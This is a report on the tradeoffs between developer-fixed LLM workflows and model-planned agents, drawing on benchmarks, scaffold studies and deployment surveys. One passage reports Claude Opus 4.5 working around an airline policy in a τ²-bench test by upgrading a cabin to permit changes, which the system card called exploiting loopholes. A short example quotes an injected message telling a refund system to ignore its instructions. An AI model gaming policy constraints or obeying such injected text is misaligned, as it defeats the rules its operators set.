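# Hand-built LLM workflows and model-planned agents: what deployment and benchmark evidence shows

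## What is the difference between a hand-built workflow and a model-planned agent?

Hand-built workflows and model-planned agents are two ways of building software on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They differ in who divides a task into smaller steps, a process called decomposition, and when. In a hand-built workflow, a developer fixes the sequence of steps, including all its branches, before the software runs. In a model-planned agent, the model chooses each step during the task and decides when to stop.

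*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a language model as a program that takes text in, puts text out and stops, with no memory between calls. Each exchange is a model call, and the input text is the prompt. To look up an order or send an email, the model needs a tool, an ordinary function in the developer's software. The model cannot run the function itself, so it writes structured text that names the function and its inputs. The surrounding software then runs the function (this is the tool call) and puts the result into the next prompt.

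The software around the model, including prompts and tool descriptions, is called the scaffold. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that makes the calls, but Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

An agent typically runs in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model picks an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model picks again. In ReAct, the best-known form of this loop, the model writes a line of reasoning before each action. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool or produces a designated final output, when an error occurs, or when the run reaches a maximum number of turns. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues,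 2024), a test of customer-service agents, limited each task to 30 actions.

### Anthropic's distinction and its advice

The most widely cited version of the distinction comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a post that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024. Workflows, in their definition, are systems in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths". Agents are systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The post then describes five workflow patterns:

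- Prompt chaining cuts a task into a fixed sequence of calls, each of which works on the output of the one before, with optional checks in code between them.
- Routing sorts an input into a category and sends each category to its own prompt and tools.
- Parallelization runs several calls at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task several times for a vote.
- Orchestrator-workers has a central model divide the task, delegate the parts to other calls and combine what comes back.
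- Evaluator-optimizer pairs a call that writes with a call that criticises, in a loop.

Orchestrator-workers is a borderline case in this list. The developer fixes the sequence of steps (divide the task, delegate the parts, combine the results), but the model decides at run time what the parts are, which brings the pattern close to Anthropic's own definition of an agent.

Anthropic recommends using the simplest approach that works. For many applications, this is a single model call with retrieved documents and examples in the prompt. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable, consistent handling, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound. Anthropic bases this advice on its experience with "dozens of teams", and its post reports no measurements comparing workflows with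 agents.

Microsoft gives somewhat different advice in its Agent Framework documentation. It recommends trying a single agent with tools first and using a workflow when the order of execution must be guaranteed. Both companies recommend starting simple, but they mean different things by it. An agent is simple to write, since it amounts to a loop and a list of tools, while a workflow takes more design but is easier to predict.

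Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. OpenAI's guide uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, and describes an agent as something that performs workflows. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's post, complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Refunds are used as an example of both categories. Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate routing, a workflow pattern, while OpenAI lists refund approval among the judgement calls that justify an agent.

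### One refund request, five systems

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a $60 lamp that arrived cracked. The shop's software has tools to verify a customer's identity, look up an order, issue a refund, send a confirmation and hand the conversation to staff. The shop's procedure is to verify the customer, check that the order arrived within the last 30 days, refund up to $100 to the card she paid with, pass anything larger to staff, and send a confirmation. At the end of her message, the customer mentions that her bank has since closed that card, which nobody at the shop considered when writing the procedure.

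In a fixed chain of calls, the developer's code runs the procedure and calls the model twice. The first call reads the email and fills in a short form with the order number, the item and the reason. The code then checks identity, date and amount, and issues the refund. The second call turns the refund record into a polite message. The form has no field for a closed card, so the customer's remark about it is lost after the first call. The shop sends $60 to the closed card and tells the customer the money is on its way. A more careful developer would have added a field for anything unusual and sent those messages to staff. Either way, the outcome depends on coverage, the share of real cases that the developer foresaw and provided a path for.

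An agent with the same tools gets only a general instruction to help customers with refunds. It will probably look up the order and verify the customer, in either sequence. Her whole message stays in the prompt at every turn, so the closed card can affect what the model does next. It may hand her over to staff or ask how else she would like the money. It may also send the refund to a card number she has just typed in, which is what a thief with her password would request. Two runs on the same message may also differ. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try, but the chance of it succeeding in all eight of eight tries at the same task was under 25%. Newer models have replaced it, but the variation between runs comes from the design as much as from the model.

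A prompted procedure is the same agent with the shop's rules added to its prompt. OpenAI recommends turning existing operating procedures or support scripts into numbered instructions for the model and adding conditional steps for edge cases. The model will usually follow the list. No rule covers the closed card, so the model improvises as the plain agent would, but with the shop's other rules as a guide.

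Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the model improvising around a written policy in a test from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model played an airline's service agent. The policy barred changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark counted a refusal as the right answer. The model instead proposed upgrading the passenger's cabin, which the policy allowed, and then moving the flights, which it allowed for the higher class. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution legitimate and insightful, but conceded that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as gaming the rules. Anthropic's system card was less approving. The passage that the blogger thezvi quotes from it in *Claude Opus 4.5* refers to "loopholes" and to a model that stayed within the letter of the policy. Whether the solution served the airline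 depends on what the airline wanted the rule to do, which the policy's text did not settle.

With an enforced procedure, the model never sees the whole list. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build one. The developer draws the procedure as a graph. When a conversation reaches a node, code inserts that node's instructions into the prompt, and at each fork an extra model call selects one of the branches that the developer drew. Our customer can mention her card while the current node is about her order number, and the model can reply sympathetically. But at the next fork no branch covers a closed card, so the extra call has to select the nearest one, and a poor choice affects the steps that follow. In the insurance procedure that Dennis and colleagues tested, putting a claim in the wrong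 category at intake led to the wrong questions and then left the claim unresolved.

The last variant is a model-written workflow, a fixed program whose steps a model wrote before the run. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced a commercial version for programmers in May 2026, in which Claude writes a script that coordinates many subordinate agents. A separate program runs the script, and according to Anthropic's documentation, people can read the script and run it again. For the shop, a model might turn the refund procedure into a program once, and the shop would run that program on every request. The closed card would cause the same trouble as in the fixed chain, unless the model had written a branch for it. If the model instead writes a new program for each customer after reading her message, it can handle the closed card, but it still can't plan for what she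 says in her next message.

### Who wrote the steps, and does code enforce them?

Two questions separate these five systems. One is who wrote the decomposition. The other is whether code forces the model to follow it.

| Form | Who wrote the steps | Does code enforce them? | The closed card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain of calls | Developer | Yes | Lost, unless the developer built a path for it |
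| Agent with tools | Model, during the run | No | Model improvises |
| Prompted procedure | Developer or other staff | No | Model improvises, with the written rules as a guide |
| Enforced procedure | Developer or other staff | Yes | Model can discuss it but has only the existing branches |
| Model-written workflow | Model, before the run | Yes | Depends on whether the model wrote a branch for it |

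The answers to both questions are the same for the fixed chain and the enforced procedure. But the model does more within a step of the enforced procedure, where it conducts a conversation, than in the fixed chain, where it fills in a form.

People often merge the questions of who writes the steps and whether they are enforced, because the usual comparison, between a fixed chain and a free agent, changes both at once. If the agent resolves more refund requests, the model may have divided the task better than the developer did. Or the developer's steps may have been fine, and the agent did better only because it could leave them when the card turned out to be closed. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. Dennis and colleagues compared a prompted procedure with an enforced one, which varies enforcement but not who wrote the steps. Comparing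 a model-written workflow with a hand-built one varies who wrote the steps and keeps enforcement constant.

Enforcement in this sense can still leave the model a good deal of choice. The model may choose which branch to take, and the system is still a hand-built workflow as long as a developer wrote every branch beforehand. Loops don't distinguish workflows from agents either, since both agents and the evaluator-optimizer pattern use them. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on Hugging Face's blog platform, proposes a better test based on who controls the next action at run time. By that test, a system is a workflow if software executes the model's plan without deviation, and an agent if the model can revise the plan midway.

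Real systems often mix the forms. Microsoft asserts, without giving figures, that most production systems place agents inside the steps of a workflow, so that code controls the process and a model handles the steps that need reasoning. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a refund system in which a script pays out the simple cases and an agent takes over the conversation in the rest. In our example, the script would handle the customer's refund if her card were open. Because the card is closed, she would get the agent, provided the script detects the problem. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, calls this style "flow engineering": the developer designs the control structure and the model makes local decisions within it. An agent can also have a fixed workflow among its tools and choose when to start it. In mixed systems, the two questions have to be asked about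 each step, because a single label for the whole system doesn't show where the model is free to decide.

### Why the price of human-written steps matters

A person can read the refund chain before it handles any customers and list everything it can do. It can refund up to $100 to the card on the order, but not to any other card, because no line of the program does that. A tester can try every branch, and a manager can remove one. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), a guide to a popular framework for building such graphs, argues for explicit steps on these grounds. It considers whether a graph makes a workflow easier to inspect, repair, pause, resume and govern, but does not address whether a graph improves the model.

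These properties appeal to people who want bounded AI systems, meaning systems whose possible actions someone can list and limit in advance. Whether people choose a workflow for these properties depends on the performance gap, which is the agent's success rate minus the workflow's when both have the same model, tools and budget. If the shop's chain resolved 94 requests in 100 and an agent resolved 95, most shops would choose the chain for its readable steps. If the chain resolved only 60, few would, and those few would face pressure from competitors using agents. The gap can also be negative, in which case the workflow performs better and choosing it involves no tradeoff between performance and boundedness.

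A fixed order is only a partial safeguard, however, because it controls which step comes next, but not whether each step's output is correct or safe. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. That figure has no effect in the fixed chain, because the refund amount comes from the order record. But even when every step runs in the right order, a message that misleads the reading call into entering "arrived damaged" will still get the sender a $60 refund, and the call that writes the confirmation could promise a replacement lamp that the shop does not stock.

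Some limits can be enforced without fixing the order of steps. In the test shop of Yao and colleagues, the code inside the tools returns an error if an agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. That check would stop our free agent from sending a refund to a stranger's card, whatever steps it took first. In their airline test, the baggage allowances were set out in the written policy rather than in code, so the agent itself had to fill in how many bags the passenger should pay for.

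## How can the performance cost of human-written steps be measured?

The performance cost of human-written steps is the performance gap introduced above, the agent's success rate minus the workflow's. It can be negative because an agent can plan its steps badly. It may skip a check, call a tool with malformed input or stop before sending the confirmation. A fixed order of steps prevents many of these mistakes but fails on the closed card. Whether the cost is positive or negative depends on which kind of failure is more common.

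Some studies instead measure what changes when a workflow replaces a single agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting change in accuracy and cost "workflow lift", so a positive lift in accuracy is a negative performance cost. It compares one agent with six workflows that each coordinate several model roles, all using GPT-4.1. Whether a workflow was more accurate than the agent depended on the benchmark. ChatEval, a workflow in which the roles debate an answer, beat the agent by 22 points on a test of following instructions but trailed it by 44 on competition mathematics. A performance cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were used to measure it.

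### What has to be equal

A comparison between a hand-built workflow and a model-planned agent isolates the effect of the human-written steps only if both systems have the same model, tools, knowledge in the prompt and computing budget, and received the same engineering effort.

Suppose the shop tests a chain it built two years ago against an agent that runs on a current model, and the agent wins by 15 points. Most of that lead might disappear if the shop moved the chain to the new model. Even if both run on the same model, the result may not hold for a different one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 20 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 6 points with GPT-5.5.

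Differences in tools can distort the result just as easily. If the agent can look up whether a card is still open and the chain cannot, the agent's success with our customer shows the value of the lookup. Starace discloses that the two scaffolds that separate planning from execution had a web search tool and a text editor, while the plain ReAct agent had a web browser. The largest gap in the study, 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, is between ReAct and the planning scaffolds, so it may partly reflect the tools. The 28-point figure also excludes runs affected by a software defect. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points.

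Knowledge is harder to equalise, because a workflow's developer puts it into the code without noticing. Suppose the shop's staff know that a refund on a gift goes to the person who paid for it. The developer builds a branch for gifts into the workflow, but tells the agent only to help customers with refunds. The agent then fails on gifts because its prompt lacks one sentence. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, give an idea of how much such text can matter. Their hand-written prompts for a single model call without tools averaged 0.56 correct across their benchmarks, but only 0.50 without the instructions that suggested a procedure. They also compared hand-built workflows with a ReAct agent that had the same model and tools, but they gave the agent a default prompt to remove the information contained in the workflow. Their comparison therefore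 measures the combined effect of the fixed steps and the developer's knowledge.

Suppose the chain makes two model calls per request and the agent makes twelve. For the price of one agent run, the shop could run the chain six times and take the most common answer. A shared step limit does not make budgets equal. Fu and colleagues allowed each run of their basic agent 15 steps, plus 10 for a search helper, but a workflow could start that agent as often as its design required. The single agent used about 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, the leanest workflow about 8,000 and ChatEval about 103,000. Fu and colleagues report token use next to accuracy, so readers can see the imbalance, but they can't tell what the single agent could have done with four times its budget.

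Unequal engineering effort is the least visible way a comparison can be unfair. If a developer spends six weeks on the chain and an afternoon on the agent's prompt, her results partly measure that difference in effort. Kumar and colleagues, most of them current or future master's students in AI, spent about six weeks building and tuning their workflows and shared software. Tuning an agent can also be expensive, and they mention some poorly planned ReAct experiments that cost hundreds of dollars. Effort can change results substantially. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software bugs with light effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with heavy effort. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. A fair test would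 at least record the hours spent on each side and let both sides tune on the same practice cases.

### A simple model of coverage

Even a perfectly equal comparison gives a result for only one mix of cases. An illustrative formula, devised for this report and not taken from any study, shows how that result changes with coverage.

Let c be the workflow's coverage, and let q be the chance that all its steps succeed on a case it covers. The workflow needs both a path for the case and a clean run along that path, so it succeeds on a share c·q of all cases. Let a be the share on which the agent succeeds. Then:

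performance cost = a − c·q

The two systems break even when c = a/q.

If a workflow has five steps that each succeed independently 98% of the time, q is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. If the agent succeeds on 80% of cases, break-even coverage is 0.80/0.904, or about 88.5%.

| Coverage | Workflow's success rate | Agent's success rate | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.9% | 80% | about −6 points |
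| 88.5% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 72.3% | 80% | about +8 points |

In this example, a developer who foresees 19 in 20 cases loses no performance by setting the steps in advance, while one who foresees 4 in 5 loses 8 percentage points. Longer chains need more coverage because q falls as steps are added. With twelve steps that each succeed 98% of the time, q is about 0.785, so the workflow would do worse than the agent's 0.80 even if it had a path for every case.

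The formula leaves out recovery from errors. Suppose a check in code caught every failed step and one retry succeeded 98% of the time. Each step would then succeed 99.96% of the time, and break-even coverage for the five-step workflow would drop to about 80%. Real checks miss some failures, so the true figure would lie between that and the formula's result.

The formula also leaves out partial success. A chain that detects the closed card and passes the customer to staff does not resolve her request, but it does far less harm than one that sends $60 to that card. The formula counts both as failures. It also counts a correct refund as a success even if the agent skipped the identity check.

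Finally, a single value of a doesn't account for the possibility that the agent may also do worse on cases the developer didn't foresee. Suppose the agent succeeds on 85% of foreseen cases and 60% of unforeseen ones. With coverage of 80%, its overall rate is still 80%, and the performance cost is still about 8 points. But if both systems are tested only on foreseen cases, the agent scores 85% and the workflow 90.4%, so the measured cost is about minus 5 points and the workflow appears to be the better system.

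### Benchmarks favour workflows, and training favours agents

Benchmarks tend to make this kind of selection because their builders must write each task down in advance and supply a way to check the answer. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management work, although it is 88% digital by their estimate. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders choosing, for convenience, fields where instructions are easy to specify and results are easy to verify.

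The finding by Wang and colleagues, who did not study workflows, suggests why benchmarks may overstate how well workflows perform. Developers can often foresee the steps in work that is easy to specify. They can also usually refine a workflow on cases similar to the test cases. For a task about working out dates, Kumar and colleagues had 75 training cases and 75 validation cases from the same collection as their 100 test cases. A shop that writes its refund procedure before it opens has no such sample. The bias is weaker when the goal is clear but the steps are hard to foresee. For example, a benchmark can specify which tests a repaired program must pass even if no one knows in advance which files need to change.

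The training of recent models, by contrast, favours letting them choose their own steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. Developers now run much of this training inside agent loops. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* described using reinforcement learning to teach both models to use tools. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models used for programming, describes reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use, with the same tools and control software. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for the Cursor code editor, likewise credits a close match between training and the model's intended use. A model trained this way has practised choosing its next action thousands of times, but it may never have practised completing the second step of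 a particular shop's refund workflow.

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how such practice can fail to carry over. A model trained in a single harness may depend on that harness's format for tool calls, its order of earlier messages, or when it prompts the model to reflect or stop. The team calls this last dependence "control-flow overfitting" and tries to prevent it by training in several harnesses, from a minimal loop to elaborate ones with explicit planning. Prompts can also go out of date. OpenAI advises developers who move to GPT-5.3-Codex to delete requests for an upfront plan or status updates, because these can make the model stop before it finishes. A workflow that opens with such a request could lose points for a reason unrelated to how it divides the task.

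How much this favours agents is uncertain, partly because the type of training matters. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separate knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to operate a given harness. They trained a small model to imitate successful runs from one harness, and its performance in another sometimes fell almost to zero even though its knowledge of the tasks had improved. Reinforcement learning in one harness caused no substantial loss in the others. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found a similar contrast. A model trained by imitation produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time in an unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 83.9% for one trained by reinforcement learning in a ReAct loop. The vendors' reports describe reinforcement learning, so their models may adapt to unfamiliar scaffolds better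 than the imitation results suggest.

Some dependence on the harness remains. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapted a coding agent's tools and automatic feedback during reinforcement learning. Removing those additions afterwards, with the model unchanged, lowered the agent's success rate by up to 7.7 points. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that scores varied by about 7 points across four harnesses, while the training itself added an estimated gain of less than 1 point. Their model was small and solved fewer than 10% of tasks in every harness, so the figure may not apply to stronger models. All these studies compare agent harnesses with each other rather than with a hand-built workflow, so they make the bias plausible but don't measure its size.

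No single experiment can remove both biases. Correcting for the choice of tasks would require a sample of live cases, including those nobody thought to write down, and someone to decide the right outcome for each. Correcting for training would require two versions of a model, one trained in loops and the other given equal practice inside fixed workflows, and few people outside the companies that train models could produce them. The biases act in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

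### Why one run per task is not enough

Most comparisons report the share of tasks a system completes on a single try, or the average over a few tries. These scores are a poor measure of consistency. For example, two agents might each score 80% on 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each try. Running each task once would not reveal this difference, but it matters in practice because a shop could route the first agent's 20 bad cases to staff, whereas the second might fail on any request.

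A stricter measure counts a task as a success only if all k runs of it succeed. If each independent run succeeds with probability p, the task's expected score is pᵏ, and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With k = 8, the first agent still scores 80%, while the second scores about 17%. In the retail test of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o's score fell steeply between one try and eight, which shows that many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do.

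Averaging repeated runs gives a more precise estimate of the single-try success rate, but it doesn't show how often a system succeeds on every attempt at a task. Le and colleagues reported averages of this kind, from up to eight attempts per task. Fu and colleagues ran their 3,302 tasks three times, and the single agent's overall score of 76.65% had a standard deviation of only 0.32 points. With so many tasks, successes and failures largely average out, so the overall score can be stable even if results on individual tasks vary between runs. If every task had a 76.65% chance of success on each run, the overall score would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points.

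Measuring consistency across repeated runs can turn the workflow's performance deficit into a lead. In the example with 80% coverage, the agent was about 8 points ahead on a single try. Suppose that all failures on covered cases are random and that the agent has the same 80% chance of success on every run of every case. The workflow would then succeed in all eight runs on about 36% of cases and the agent on about 17%, a 19-point lead for the workflow. If the agent instead failed on the same fifth of cases every time, it would succeed in all eight runs on 80% of cases and lead by 44 points.

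## What do companies run in production, and why?

Most of the deployed systems that researchers have examined closely follow a fixed sequence of steps. The main source is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the engineers behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in final pilots, and ran an online survey of people who build agents. The survey drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some results rest on about 30 answers.

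In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its model explore without such constraints. In the survey, Pan and colleagues asked how many steps a system can take before it needs input from a user. Of the 60 people who answered for a deployed system, 68% chose ten or fewer, including 47% who chose four or fewer.

Pan and colleagues present these two results together as evidence that structured workflows dominate, but the step count only measures how many steps a system takes before a person intervenes. It doesn't show whether a developer or the model planned those steps. An agent that plans how to handle refunds and asks staff to approve each payment may take only four steps between approvals, while a chain of 20 fixed calls may run overnight with nobody watching.

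"Structured workflow" is also a broad category. Nine of the systems retrieve documents as they work, and the designs range from single agents that fetch them through tool calls to pipelines with more than 20 subtasks. The interviewed teams said they limit the model's behaviour through prompts and a small set of tools. Some of the 16 may therefore prompt the model to follow a procedure rather than enforce it.

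### A fixed sequence with free steps inside it

One of the 16, which Pan and colleagues anonymize as C01, helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. The system looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. That order never changes, but the model completes each subtask on its own. During the coverage lookup, for example, it might read the policy's exclusions before or after its list of benefits, but the check for medical necessity would still come next. Another model scores the system's confidence in each response. Human experts check the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

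C01 is closest to the enforced procedure in the refund shop example. Developers set the main steps, and the model decides how to break each one into smaller steps. A company whose system is counted among the 16 workflows may therefore still let its model do more than fill in forms.

Zafin, a Toronto company that makes pricing software for banks, uses a similar design for the agents that write code for its own products. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) is a first-hand account of the platform. The platform fixes the order of steps, and people must approve the work at intake, after the plan and after the result. Within a step, the agent chooses its own approach but must provide the required evidence to finish. If something is ambiguous, the agent can call a tool that sends a question to a person, and the work item waits for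 the answer. A similar tool would have let the refund shop's enforced procedure handle the closed card, which no branch covered.

Zafin's staff tried the platform on 49 real feature requests. Developers and their supervisors estimated that it reduced effort by 38% on one codebase and 76% on another. These are a vendor's own estimates, relative to a guess at how long the work would have taken without the platform, and Daya and colleagues say they don't establish a causal gain. The study also didn't compare the platform with an agent that chose the order of its own steps, so the savings can't be attributed to the fixed outer steps.

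The team that allowed unconstrained exploration, C09, uses its agent to move programs between versions of Spark, a system for processing large data sets. The agent works in a sandbox isolated from the live system, and its changes have to pass automated checks before they go any further.

### Why teams fix the steps

Many of the workflows began as business processes. A hospital or an insurer already has an order for reviewing a request, and its staff know what each stage should produce. Pan and colleagues found that teams adapted these processes instead of building a fully autonomous agent. Teams also wanted to control what the system does and give experts a place to check it. A fixed sequence suits expert review because the reviewer receives the same kind of document at the same point every time. Of the 31 respondents who described how they check their deployed system's output, 74% rely on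 people, often alongside automated methods.

Reliability is the reason Pan and colleagues stress most, and they call it the main obstacle to development. Their interviews support this with accounts of errors that grow with the complexity of the task. The survey evidence is thinner. Although 38% of respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, only 29 people with deployed systems answered, and the category also covers speed, scale and computing resources.

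Teams can control an agent without fixing the order of its steps. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One such agent investigates faults in live software and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams use sandboxes, and one built a layer of restricted functions between the agent and its production tools. These limits apply whatever order the model works in, as does the refund shop's check on payment methods. Teams that also fix the order seem to want something more, such as predictable points for review or a process their colleagues already recognise.

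Daya and colleagues consider it unacceptable in regulated industries to rely on a model whose output varies to enforce a process. A bank that accepts this argument would keep its fixed steps even if a model-planned agent completed more requests, because it has to prove to an auditor that each approval took place.

Speed and running costs appear to have had less influence. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams described model charges as negligible next to the pay of the nurses or engineers whose time the systems save. The teams said this in 2025, when most of the systems ran briefly and under close supervision.

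### New models can break old scaffolds

Changes in the model still affect companies that use a fixed design. Pan and colleagues report that scaffolds, prompts and tests become fitted to a particular model's behaviour and can break with a newer one. For this reason, the team behind C10, a system that assists software developers throughout a project, kept older models running alongside newer ones. OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-5.3-Codex reflects a similar problem.

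Pan and colleagues cite only C10 for this, and they don't say how often upgrades cause such trouble. Model-planned agents have the problem too, since their prompts and tool descriptions also suit some models better than others. But a pipeline with 20 subtasks may have 20 prompts to recheck, and if the format of one step's output changes, it can break the next step.

Fourteen of the 20 teams use models as supplied, without further training. Teams said that further training takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes, whereas a developer can edit a prompt in an afternoon. In the survey, people wrote the prompts for 79% of deployed systems, either by hand or with a model's help, and 9% of systems used software that optimises prompts automatically.

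### Does a common design perform as well?

There is little sign that companies have compared hand-built workflows with model-planned agents. These results are therefore weak evidence that workflows perform as well as agents, even though companies with money at stake have reason to switch to whatever performs better.

Only 39% of survey respondents with deployed systems had compared theirs with an alternative, and 83% of those preferred their new system. These percentages are consistent with 12 of 31 respondents and 10 of those 12. The alternatives were existing software, conventional automation or people doing the work, so none of these comparisons tested a language-model workflow against an agent. Another 26% of respondents said that no meaningful alternative existed. Interviewed teams explained that the old process was often a mixture of software, documents and human steps, which is hard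 to score as a single system.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a system. An A/B test could compare a workflow with an agent, but Pan and colleagues describe none that did. Of the five teams with a benchmark, four built it from existing material such as logs and support tickets. A fair measure of coverage requires a sample of live cases, and this material comes close to one because customers wrote the tickets without knowing which cases the developer had foreseen.

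Teams had few public benchmarks they could use because, as Wang and colleagues found, these benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics. Pan and colleagues found that companies in regulated fields had to pay experts to write and label test cases, which took months for C01.

The sampling adds further uncertainty. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their professional network at large technology companies, then recruited others through contacts and events about agents. They distributed the survey through similar events, an online course and social media. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample, finding 16 workflows would be consistent with a true share of about 58% to 92%. Pan and colleagues present the study as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work and warn against reading its figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

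Pan and colleagues also studied only systems that had reached production or a pilot. Without knowing how many abandoned projects used fixed steps, we can't tell whether fixed steps help a project succeed. If four in five failures were also workflows, the design would have made no visible difference. In the full survey, which includes prototypes and research systems, builders allowed more steps between human interventions than in the deployed group. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that teams constrain their systems more as deployment approaches. But they did not follow the same systems over time, and the freer prototypes may instead have failed too often to reach production.

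A company can also have good reason to choose the system with the lower success rate. Suppose the refund shop's chain resolves 85 requests in 100 and passes the other 15 to staff, while an agent resolves 95 and gets five wrong without anyone noticing. A manager who has to answer for wrong refunds may well pick the chain, even though it resolves ten fewer requests. Pan and colleagues conclude that companies do something similar, deliberately giving up some capability to gain control. If they are right, the popularity of workflows is evidence that companies will accept lower performance. Pan and colleagues did not measure how much performance companies give up, or whether they give up any.

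### Has practice changed since 2025?

Newer models have since replaced the ones the interviewed teams were using, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. More recent surveys show wider use of agents, but they can't show whether those systems plan their own steps.

The consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. These figures are based on employees' descriptions of their own companies, and nobody inspected the software.

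McKinsey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". The owner of C01 could reasonably report using agents under that definition, because the model plans its work within each subtask. Some of the growth may therefore be in fixed workflows that contain agents. The same uncertainty affects a result that appears to favour agents. Among the 92 respondents who said AI produced significant value and at least 5% of their company's operating profit, 40% were scaling agents other than coding agents, compared with 15% of everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of this group had also fundamentally redesigned their work processes, compared with a quarter of the others, so Tinkoff and colleagues can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the redesign.

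Records of actual use avoid the weaknesses of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's public interface. Claude classified each call from its surrounding text. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may also review the results later, and Anthropic can't see that review.

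The close supervision that Pan and colleagues found seems to have continued into early 2026, at least among Anthropic's customers. The data is less informative about whether developers' code or models choose the steps, because Anthropic counted any AI system with tools as an agent and could not reliably link separate requests into a single run. Three tool calls in a row look the same in this sample whichever chose their order.

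### Coding agents are the main exception

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. This overstates the share of systems used for coding, because a programming task involves many calls and each call was equally likely to be sampled. Even so, programming is where people have gone furthest in letting a model choose its own steps. In the McKinsey survey, 31% of respondents from large companies said they were scaling coding agents.

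The usual explanation is that code is easy to check. Developers can see whether a program compiles, and a test suite can show within minutes that a change has broken something. Among the interview cases, C09 and C12, which rewrites database queries to run faster, had this kind of feedback. C01's developers, by contrast, might learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval was delayed or someone lost money. With fast tests, a team can judge the result and worry less about how it was produced. Anthropic makes a similar argument and adds that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort. No one has tested this explanation directly. One rival explanation is that programmers built these tools for themselves and could fix them when they failed.

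Anthropic's records of Claude Code, its coding agent, show how long the agent works on its own. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

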